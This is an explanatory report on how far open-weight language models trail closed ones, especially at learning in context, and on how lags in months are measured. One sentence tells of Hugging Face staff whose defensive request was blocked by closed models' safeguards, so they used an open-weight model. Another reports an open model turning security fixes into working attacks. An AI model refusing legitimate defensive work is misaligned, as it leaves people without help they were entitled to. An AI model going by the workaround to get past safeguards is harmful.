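# How far open-weight language models trail proprietary ones at learning new information in context, and what that says about progress toward capable agents

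## Open-weight models, closed models, and learning without retraining

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. It does this using its weights, or parameters, a very long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training text well. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the model can still take on new tasks. When a user puts worked examples, an unfamiliar rule or a company handbook into the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers), the model can often apply them at once. Researchers call this in-context learning.

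Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, while others sell access and keep the weights private. RedMonk's *Open and Closed* (2026), a survey by a firm of software analysts, describes all the leading models as proprietary. A narrower question is whether open-weight models trail by as much at learning in context. This interests people who forecast the arrival of capable agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, because such tasks repeatedly involve facts that were not in the training data. People disagree about how well scores for learning in context predict success at these tasks.

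### Weights, licences and countries

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Users can reach a closed model, also called "proprietary" or "commercial", only by sending text to a service run by its developer or a partner. Downloading the weights lets a firm run and adapt the model on its own machines, keep control of its data and avoid depending on the provider, as news.at explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, its report on a release by the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

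However, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs far more memory than any home computer has. Its roughly 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. According to Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, Alibaba's smaller open-weight model is light enough for a home machine because it has about 35 billion main parameters and uses some 3.8 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

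A developer also can't supervise a model once someone has downloaded it. The Japanese technology site @IT recounts an example from a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked closed models for help with the defence, but the models' safeguards blocked the request, so the staff turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

"Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight". It means that people can inspect, change and rebuild software from its source, and a language model's source includes its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the account of the training data that the definition requires. There are exceptions outside that sample. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights,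 data and training code of a national model.

Licences can add further restrictions. Moonshot lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports two commercial conditions. A company that offers the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. RedMonk uses "open weight" only for models with such restrictions and calls those under a standard licence "fully open". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses "open weight" for any release that makes the core parameters public, which is the more useful definition for discussing who can run a model.

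Whether a model is open-weight depends on the individual release, and the developer's name or nationality is a poor guide. The tendency to equate "open-weight" with "Chinese" is understandable, since all seventeen Chinese models in RedMonk's May 2026 survey were open in some way, while 64% of the forty-two American ones were closed. But in November Alibaba released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Eighteen days later it published the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence. Among American developers, Nvidia and Thinking Machines have released open-weight models, Nemotron and Inkling respectively. OpenAI released GPT-2 as an open model, kept GPT-3 closed and then returned to open weights with gpt-oss, while Meta moved from the open Llama models to the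 closed Muse Spark.

The gap also depends on when a model starts to count as open-weight. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models and combines the results into an index, gave Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic, 58 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. It counted Kimi as open-weight but noted that Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download that day scored 32. Open-weight models therefore trailed by 12 points if a promised release counts, and by 26 if it doesn't.

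### A card game taught in three ways

A language model with weights θ computes p(y | x, θ), the probability of each possible answer y given the prompt x and the weights. Training changes θ, whereas learning in context leaves θ fixed and works entirely through x.

Suppose someone invents a card game and never publishes it. Two players each lay down a card, and the higher card wins unless both are of the same suit, in which case the lower wins. A language model's training text describes many card games, and in most of them high cards beat low ones. If the model is asked whether the jack or the six of hearts wins, without being given the rules, it will probably answer "the jack", which is wrong.

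One way to teach the game is to put three sample hands in the prompt. The nine of spades beat the four of hearts, the four of clubs beat the nine of clubs, and the two of diamonds beat the king of diamonds. The prompt doesn't state the rule, and the hands also fit other rules (perhaps high cards win only when there is a spade on the table). The model has to choose the most likely pattern and apply it to the hearts. This is few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task in context from a handful of worked examples.

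Another way is to give the model the rulebook. Suppose it is twelve pages long and covers bidding, scoring and a rule that a seven played second beats every other card. With no pattern left to guess, the hard part is finding the rules that apply to a particular hand and combining them correctly, even where they contradict every familiar game. The researchers at Tencent and Fudan University who built the benchmark CL-bench call this context learning.

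The model can instead play ten rounds with no rules or examples, seeing only who won after each pair of cards. If it learns, it does better in the later rounds than in the early ones. This is incremental learning, in which information arrives piece by piece and some of it depends on the model's own moves. For example, a model that never matches the opponent's suit will not learn that matching suits reverse the order.

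The weights are the same after the tenth round as before the first, so a new conversation starts without any trace of the game unless some software has saved notes and puts them back into the prompt. To teach the game by changing the weights, a developer trains the model further on thousands of recorded hands, and afterwards it can play from an empty prompt. Anyone with enough hardware can do this to an open-weight model, but users of a closed model can do it only if the company offers it as a service. Owners of open-weight models therefore have a second way to teach the game, which a test of learning in context does not measure.

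### Level and learning gain

A model can score well at the card game without having learned it. If the suits differ in 55 of a test's 100 pairs of cards, a model that always applies the ordinary rule, high beats low, gets those 55 right without seeing any sample hands. A model that scores 60% with three sample hands in its prompt has therefore learned very little from them. In a harder test, where the suits differ in only 5 of 100 pairs, the ordinary rule scores 5%, so a model that reaches 40% with the sample hands has learned a good deal.

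The score reached is the level. The learning gain is the part of the level that is due to the new information, measured against the same model without that information:

learning gain = score with the information − score without it

The score rises 5 points on the easier test, from 55% to 60%, and 35 points on the harder one, from 5% to 40%. The gain on the easier test is smaller partly because a model that starts at 55% can gain at most 45 points. But it is also smaller as a share of the possible gain, at a ninth (5 of 45 points) compared with more than a third (35 of 95) on the harder test. Small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 questions and two independent runs, the standard error of the difference between 55% and 60% is about 7 points, so a 5-point gain could be due to chance alone.

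The distinction between a model's score and its gain from the prompt matters when comparing an open-weight model with a closed one. A closed model that starts with more relevant knowledge can score higher while gaining no more from the prompt than the open-weight model.

Few-shot learning in this sense became a research subject of its own with GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested the 175-billion-parameter model with no worked examples in the prompt, with one, and with as many as would fit, usually between ten and a hundred, without updating its weights. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many, a total gain of 6.9 points. Larger models tended to benefit more from the examples than smaller ones.

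Contamination means that test material, or close copies of it, was in a model's training data. A test can avoid it by using an invented card game instead of whist. If the game's rules had been on the web, the model might play well with an empty prompt, so its level would overstate how well it learns in context and its learning gain would shrink. Test-makers also guard against contamination by keeping their questions secret, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on private test sets or held-back answers.

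A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts during a test. A harness that copies the record of earlier rounds into each new prompt gives the card player a memory that another harness might not. RedMonk warns that scores can vary widely with such differences in setup, and two recent sets of results look like an example. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot's own figures put the closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, just ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 66.4% to 65.7%. In charts that Alibaba published in November, Stan reports, Opus 5.5 was well behind Kimi K3.1, at 59.6 to 67.2. A different harness could produce this difference, and so could a different effort setting, which governs how much computation a model uses on an answer. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on Artificial Analysis's index at low effort and 58 at the maximum.

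A model's task horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The model may finish them much sooner than the person would. The best-known figures come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Using METR's data, Mozilla gives a horizon of about twelve hours for the closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

### The models of December 2026

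At the start of December 2026 these were the main models on either side:

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | Closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | Closed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | Closed |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | China | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Open, Moonshot's own licence |
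| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Open |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | China | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon | United States | Open |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models, including Amazon's Ergo, with closed ones at the beginning of December, when several of the closed models were only weeks old. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all customers, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

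Different rankings put different closed models first. Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November with 65 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Gemini 4 Carbon came first in the last full week of November and Fable 5.2 came eighth, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was twenty-seventh there, five places below its predecessor, Kimi K3.

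Forecasters watch the gap between open-weight and closed models, which Epoch AI estimates at some months, because it suggests how soon an ability that first appears behind one company's controls will be available to anyone with the hardware. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The gap may also affect how far the leading developers can slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that America's lead over China sets the limit, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

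## What a gap is and how it is expressed in months

Researchers can express the gap between open-weight and closed models in points on a test, in learning gain or in months. One of these measures can grow while another stays the same. Most published estimates are in months, and a single choice about how to count can increase such an estimate by half.

### Points, learning gain and months

The difference in points is the best closed score on a given day minus the best open-weight score on that day. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's main index, a difference of 18 points. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps its tests fixed over time, Raschka put the same two models at 368 and 337. That difference is larger, at 31 points,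 but it is only 8% of the leader's score, compared with 28% on the main index.

Points can have a fixed meaning if the scale is built for it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

CAISI estimates every a and d from the full table of results, then rescales so that a 200-point increase roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 evaluation, the closed model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about twelve, so GPT-5.5 should solve nearly 60% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving.

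But the difference still depends on which tests the scale includes. On one set of school competition problems, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96%, with little room left to improve. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

The difference in learning gain is one model's gain minus the other's. Suppose a closed model scores 50% on the invented card game without the rulebook and 80% with it, while an open-weight model scores 35% and 70%. The closed model leads by 10 points in level, but the open-weight model gains more from the rulebook, 35 points to 30. As a share of the possible gain, the closed model does slightly better, with 60% (30 of 50 points) to 54% (35 of 65). Which model learns better therefore depends on the comparison used.

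The lag is the time between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to reach it. In this invented pair of series, open-weight models always arrive four months later. The best closed model scores 20 in month 0, and then:

| Month | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Difference in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 4 months |
| 8 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 4 months |
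| 12 | 38 | 30 | 8 | 4 months |
| 16 | 48 | 38 | 10 | 4 months |
| 20 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 4 months |

The difference in points triples although the open-weight models are no further behind in time. The difference is the lag multiplied by the closed models' rate of improvement, which rose from 1 point a month at the start to 3 at the end. The difference can also shrink while the lag stays the same. If no closed model beats 60 during the next four months, an open-weight model catches up in month 24 and the difference falls to zero, although catching up still took four months.

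A firm choosing a model today cares about the points. Forecasters need the lag, which also allows comparisons between tests with different scales.

### The threshold method

To measure a lag, a researcher can set thresholds on a benchmark, for example one at every 5 percentage points. Each threshold that both kinds of model have reached gives one lag, the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model first doing so. A strong new open-weight model often reaches several thresholds at once. If the same closed model was the first to reach all of them, the researcher counts the pair only once on that benchmark, because it is one observation.

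OpenAI released o1-preview, an early closed model that reasons at length before it answers, on 12 September 2024. It was the first model to cross several thresholds on various benchmarks. R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to cross a number of them. The gap on those thresholds was 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Raschka also gets 130 days for R1, using the Progress Index.

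*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applies the method to WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. It shows each lag as a horizontal line from the closed model to the open-weight one, and cautions that it has very little data to extrapolate from. Steps of 5 points give at most twenty lags per benchmark, and usually far fewer. Smaller steps give more lags, but then a point or two of luck is enough to change when a lag starts or ends.

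Raschka measures the lag using each major open-weight model's own score rather than fixed thresholds. He counts back from the day the model's weights became public to the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten that score. By this count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day and drops only when a stronger open-weight model comes out, so figures from release days show it at its lowest.

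The same method gives a lag of 175 days for Amazon's Ergo at its release on 1 December. The lag for open-weight models as a group is shorter, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed Ergo's score on 4 November, 148 days after the first closed model reached it.

Epoch AI avoids the problem of release days by averaging the lag over every day in a period. It also has to decide when two models count as level, because the scores on its index are estimates with a margin of error. In its October 2025 study, it counted DeepSeek-V2, at 125 points, as having caught up with GPT-4, at 126, because the difference was not statistically significant.

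In the May 2026 study, Epoch made explicit its rule for when an open-weight model has caught up. It resampled its benchmark scores at random many times, with some scores appearing twice and others not at all, and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counted it as having caught up. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months on the same data when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher. The 5% rule is lenient because a model can pass it while probably still being worse.

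The lag also depends on the test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated network attacks that require a long series of steps, it performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2.

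Comparisons across several years need a common scale, which is why Raschka chose an index with fixed tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that using one set of benchmarks for all historical models is a mistake, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, there are no thresholds left to cross, while a test hard enough for the newest models may put all the older ones near zero. Replacing the tests solves this, but a change in the lag may then come from the new tests rather than from the models. A fixed index therefore seems safe for comparisons over a year or so, but doubtful for comparisons over five years.

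### Looking back and looking forward

A backward-looking gap is how much earlier a closed model first reached the level of a given open-weight model. The forward-looking gap is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. People who want to know when today's best abilities will spread need the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until an open-weight model catches up.

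For o1-preview and R1, the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are both 4.3 months, but they apply to different dates. The backward-looking gap applies to January 2025, when R1 came out, and the forward-looking gap to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and nobody yet knew how long the wait would be.

A threshold that no open-weight model has crossed has no end date, so the backward-looking gap excludes it. On 3 December, for example, no open-weight model had matched the score of 368 that Fable 5.2 had reached on the Progress Index 24 days earlier. Those 24 days do not affect the 93-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is measured from the date in September when a closed model reached a lower score.

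Leaving out thresholds that open-weight models have not yet reached does little harm if the researcher dates each lag by the open-weight release, because this treats every date the same way. It is misleading if the researcher dates each lag by the closed release. Suppose closed models cross one threshold in January and another in February, and open-weight models take three months to reach the first and twelve to reach the second. In June only the three-month lag is complete, so the gap at the start of the year appears to be three months. By the following February both lags are complete, and their average is seven and a half months. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they count the time so far as a minimum.

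If open-weight developers stopped improving their models, the backward-looking gap would not show it. No new lags would be recorded, and the last one on the chart would still look current. Daily averages such as Epoch's avoid this problem because an ageing model's lag keeps growing.

Any figure for the forward-looking gap is a forecast. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to past lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, though on a different index, the Progress Index. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow instead, to up to nine months for Chinese models, because of tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). A straight line through past lags does not account for such changes. If extended far enough, it also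 becomes negative, which would mean that open-weight models were reaching new scores first.

### Errors that lengthen or shorten the lag

Every score involves some luck, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Suppose five closed models would each solve 48% of tasks in the long run. On a test of 100 tasks, each has about a 38% chance of scoring 50% or more, and there is about a 91% chance that at least one of them will. If only one equally good open-weight model is tested, the chance is 38%. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so luck tends to make the closed models' crossing date too early and the measured lag too long.

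Untested models can make the measured lag too long or too short. If nobody tested the first open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. It comes out too short if the untested model is the first closed one, because the measurement then starts too late. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that its estimate of the current gap was probably too large, since it had too few results for recent open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. A researcher can reduce the error by discarding any threshold that an important untested model would probably have crossed first, although this takes judgement.

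Self-reported scores tend to shorten the apparent lag when they come from the open-weight developer, who chooses which tests to publish and how to run them. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. In CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it performed level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Closed developers also publish flattering scores, which lengthen the apparent lag by making their models seem to reach a given level of capability earlier than they did.

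Independent testers can also underrate a model by running it badly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluated another Chinese open-weight model, used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics problems. Without the prompt, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have overestimated the lag.

A related problem affects only open-weight models. Many are too large for a tester's own machines, so the tester rents access from a company that hosts them. Epoch AI's results include runs on two such hosts, Fireworks and Together. A host may set up a model incorrectly or store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The model then does worse than it should, which makes the measured lag too long. The error is probably larger on secret tests, because testers have a reason to avoid the developer's own service, where the developer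 could see the questions.

CAISI dealt with this by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and running them on cloud servers it controlled. It used a version with 8-bit numbers instead of the full 16-bit one, since Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its users. To check for mistakes, CAISI repeated two of the tests for which Z.ai had published results, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching scores. This is good evidence that the setup worked for short questions, but the check could have missed a fault that appears only after hours of work with tools.

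Release dates can give the wrong gap even when the scores are right. A closed developer may finish a model months before the public can use it, or never release it. Epoch AI says developers hold models back for safety, commercial and competitive reasons, so it expects its estimate to understate the true gap. An open-weight model's weights may also come out on a different date from when people first use the model. Counting from the day Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro, eight days before the weights came out, would cut its gap from 64 days to 56.

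The right date to use depends on the question. Public release dates show how long outsiders wait between using an ability through a company's service and running it themselves. Comparing how fast the developers' research advances would require the dates they finished their models, which they rarely publish.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. Luck and poor hosting lengthen the measured lag, while unreleased closed models and flattering scores from open-weight developers shorten it. DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures for V4 Pro differ by six months, which is more than Epoch's average lag, so the choice of tests and of who runs them probably matters more than the other errors.

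### Measuring a lag in learning

These lags all measure general ability or a particular skill such as hacking. One evaluator found that a single model lagged by four months on one kind of hacking task and seven on another, so a lag on a general index is weak evidence of the lag in learning in context. Measuring that lag directly requires testing how well open-weight and proprietary models learn in context under the same conditions.

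The reasoning budget, or effort setting, is one of those conditions. In Epoch AI's October 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 with no reasoning and 142.4 with a reasoning budget of up to 32,000 tokens. That 4.4-point difference is more than half of the average gap of 7 points between open-weight and closed models. A test that gave one group a large budget and the other a small one could create most of a gap or hide it.

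The models should also run in the same harness. CAISI ran its agent tests of V4 Pro with one simple agent program and a fixed token limit for each benchmark. Identical conditions can still favour one side, as Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows, so it would be sensible to run each model twice, once in the common harness and once with the settings its developer recommends.

The test also has to include a score without the new information, because a lag in the score with that information can be quite different from a lag in learning gain. Suppose that in January a closed model scores 30% without a supplied text and 60% with it. Its successor in July scores 50% and 75%, and an open-weight model in September scores 22% and 55%. If the threshold is a score of 55% with the text, the open-weight model is eight months behind. But it gained 33 points from the text, more than either closed model, so it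 has no lag in learning gain.

The closed models' gain fell from 30 points to 25 because the newer model knew more beforehand. On a test that uses invented material, every model starts near zero, so its score is almost the same as its gain. This removes most of the effect of prior knowledge.

A comparison of two gains is also noisier than a single gain, because it uses four scores instead of two. With 100 questions per score and results near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points for a single gain and about 10 for the difference between two gains, so a lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Using four times as many questions would halve these errors.

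Finally, measuring a lag in months requires scores from models released at different times. A single round of testing shows the gap in points, but it gives the gap in months only if it includes older closed models. Anyone who has kept the weights can still test an open-weight model from 2024, but researchers lose access to a closed model once its developer withdraws it. A researcher who creates a learning test today may therefore be unable to find out when closed models first reached a given score. The safest course is to test closed models as they are released and keep the questions secret until open-weight models have caught up.

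## Learning a pattern from a few examples

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt can help a model identify a task it already knows from training, which researchers call task recognition, or teach it a rule it didn't know, which is called task learning. Both raise the score, but only task learning shows that a model can cope with something new.

Suppose the prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". A model that has read millions of reviews needs the examples only to see that it should judge the reviewer's opinion. Now suppose someone swaps the labels, so that "negative" marks the enthusiastic reviews. An ideal learner would weigh the examples against its expectations:

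odds of the swapped rule = odds before the examples × how much better the swapped rule explains each example

Suppose the learner initially thinks the swapped rule is a thousand times less likely than the ordinary one, and expects either rule to get 90% of labels right. Each swapped example is then nine times as likely under the swapped rule (90% against 10%). After three examples, the odds of the swapped rule are 729 to 1,000, which still favours the ordinary rule. After four, they are 6,561 to 1,000, and the learner starts answering by the swapped rule. A stronger initial expectation takes more examples to overturn, and no number of examples can teach a rule that starts with a probability of zero. Language models may not calculate anything like this, but the arithmetic shows why the same four examples can be enough for one task and too few for another.

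### Telling recognition from learning

One test is to label each review "positive" or "negative" at random. A model that only recognises the task will keep its usual accuracy, while one that learns from the labels will fall towards chance. The gap is wider when the labels are swapped, because a model that only recognises the task scores close to 0% by the new rule and a good learner scores close to 100%. Researchers can also invent a rule, as in the card game where the lower card wins within a suit, so that the model has no familiar task to recognise.

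The way performance changes as examples are added also helps distinguish recognition from learning. Recognition tends to produce a jump after the first example or two and little afterwards, while learning should continue as long as new examples rule out wrong guesses. By this standard, most of GPT-3's improvement on trivia questions in Brown and colleagues' study was probably recognition. More than half of the 6.9-point gain came with the first example, and a trivia question on one topic doesn't contain the answer to a question on another.

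*From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a model fails to learn a pattern from examples. Every training sequence consists of three blocks, such as *aba*, *cdc* and *efe*, in which the third symbol repeats the first. The prompt then shows blocks in which the third symbol repeats the second, *abb* and *cdd*, and stops after *ef*. The right continuation is *f*, but accuracy is zero however many examples the prompt contains, both in a mathematical proof and in an experiment. A large language model could well solve the same puzzle, because text from the web has a great many patterns and this training data had only one. Still, the result shows that extra examples can't always make up for a lack of variety in training.

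### From sixteen examples to a thousand

*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest data on how performance changes with the number of examples. It tested fifteen models from 2024, giving them between 4 and 2,048 examples of a hidden rule. Each rule is a short computer program from one of three public collections of coding problems. The model sees only inputs and outputs, such as pairs of numbers and the larger of each pair, and has to give the exact output for a new input. The researchers generated 20,000 new examples per program, so a model could not have memorised the answers, but it could have seen the programs in training and recognised one from its outputs.

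OpenAI's two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, did best on the full set of 693 programs, though with less than 70% right. Yan and colleagues also picked out 300 programs on which additional examples should help most, and asked ten questions about each. Six of the models had these accuracies on them, in per cent:

| Model | 16 examples | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 56.3 |
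| GPT-4o | 51.8 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.2 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 36.3 | 40.2 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 |

Even on programs chosen so that more examples would help, going from 16 to 64 examples raises accuracy by only 2 to 5 points. Accuracy hardly rises after that, and it falls for every model from 256 to 1,024 examples. Prompts with 1,024 examples rarely exceeded a model's context limit, so Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to distraction, in which the less useful examples draw attention away from the useful ones.

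Mistral Large 2 is the only open-weight model among the six. It trails Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22 points with 16 examples and by 31 with 1,024, which suggests that long prompts hurt it more. Between 16 and 64 examples it gains 3.9 points, about as much as the closed models. But this gain looks less like learning in light of a control experiment that lengthened the prompt by repeating the same 16 examples instead of adding new ones. Four closed models did clearly better with new examples than with repeats, while Mistral Large 2 did almost equally well with either.

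Mistral Large 2 also trailed partly because it was worse at applying the rules it found. With 16 examples, its score rose from 36.3% when it answered directly to 42.0% when it wrote a program that fitted the examples and a computer ran that program on the new input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score slipped from 58.6% to 57.7%. The gap shrank from 22 points to 16, so testing only direct answers can overstate how far a model trails at inferring rules.

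In another experiment the researchers falsified some of the outputs, which is close to scrambling the labels. With 64 examples, accuracy dropped only slightly when up to an eighth were wrong, and it remained respectable when three quarters were. A model could have done this by recognizing a familiar program and ignoring the examples, or by finding the one program that fit the 16 true examples and disregarding the rest. The second explanation is plausible because the table shows that accuracy with 16 true examples alone is nearly as high as with 64. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to falsify every example.

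These models are now two years old, and one open-weight model can't represent all the others. The study's controls are more useful than the size of the gap it found, because nobody seems to have repeated those controls on the open-weight and closed models of 2026.

### Categories that examples fail to teach

Few-shot learning can also work for one part of a task and fail for another. In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) asked two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to make up credit card transactions resembling those in a real dataset. The prompt listed the fields of a record and gave 0, 1, 5 or 10 real records as examples. Each model generated records until 10,000 were in the right format.

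To compare the made-up records with the real ones, the researchers used the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is the share of real records with the value x and Q(x) the share of generated ones. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no values in common. The table gives the average for seven numerical fields, such as the amount and the location, and the distance for the cardholder's job, which has 494 possible values.

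| Examples | Numbers, Qwen | Numbers, Mistral | Job, Qwen | Job, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The numbers became far more realistic, but the jobs hardly changed, and both models kept generating a small set of common occupations. Neither produced any fraudulent transactions, although at the real rate of 0.58%, about 58 in 10,000 should have been fraudulent. Pelusi and colleagues call this categorical prior lock-in, because the examples fail to shift the expectations about categories that the model learned in training. They argue that this failure is inherent in learning without weight updates and that no prompt will fix it.

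The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the models may have lacked information rather than the ability to use it. The most common job accounts for only 0.75% of the real records, so the jobs in ten examples can cover at most 7.5% of them. A model that used only the jobs in its prompt could not get its distance below 0.925, and Mistral's 0.95 is not much worse. Ten records drawn at random would include a fraud only about 6% of the time. A prompt with several hundred records would be a fairer test.

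The results for gender fit the name even less well. With no examples, Qwen's distance from the real distribution was 0.13 and Mistral's was almost zero. With ten examples, the distances rose to 0.44 and 0.30, so the examples did shift both models' predictions, but away from the real distribution.

Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, worked much better for one of the models. After training on a tenth of the real data, Qwen's distance for jobs fell to 0.16, and it produced 12 fraudulent transactions. Mistral became unreliable, with 41% of its attempts in the wrong format, and after training on half of the data it produced no valid record in 1,000 attempts. Records from the retrained models were also closer to real records than real records are to each other, which is a concern if the data is private. The study included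 no closed models, so it can't show whether they would have learned the categories better from ten examples.

### A grid puzzle and who can solve it

Most of the recent few-shot scores for both kinds of model come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles. François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, in 2024. Each puzzle has at least two worked examples, usually three, and each example is a pair of grids, one before and one after some hidden change. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell has one of ten colours, which language models receive as digits. The model has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Here is a much simplified puzzle, with 0 for an empty cell:

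```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test
Before    2 0 0        0 0 0        0 4 0        5 6 0
          0 0 0        3 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 7
          0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0

After     0 0 2        0 0 0        0 4 0        ? ? ?
          0 0 0        0 0 3        0 0 0        ? ? ?
          0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        ? ? ?
```

In the first example the 2 moves from the top left corner to the top right. The rule could be to turn the grid a quarter-turn clockwise, slide everything to the right edge, or reflect the grid from left to right. The second example rules out the quarter-turn, which would have put the 3 in the middle of the top row. The third rules out sliding, because the 4 stays where it is. Only reflection remains, so the answer has 0 6 5 in the top row, 7 0 0 in the middle row and zeros in the bottom row. Real puzzles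 have larger grids and often combine several rules.

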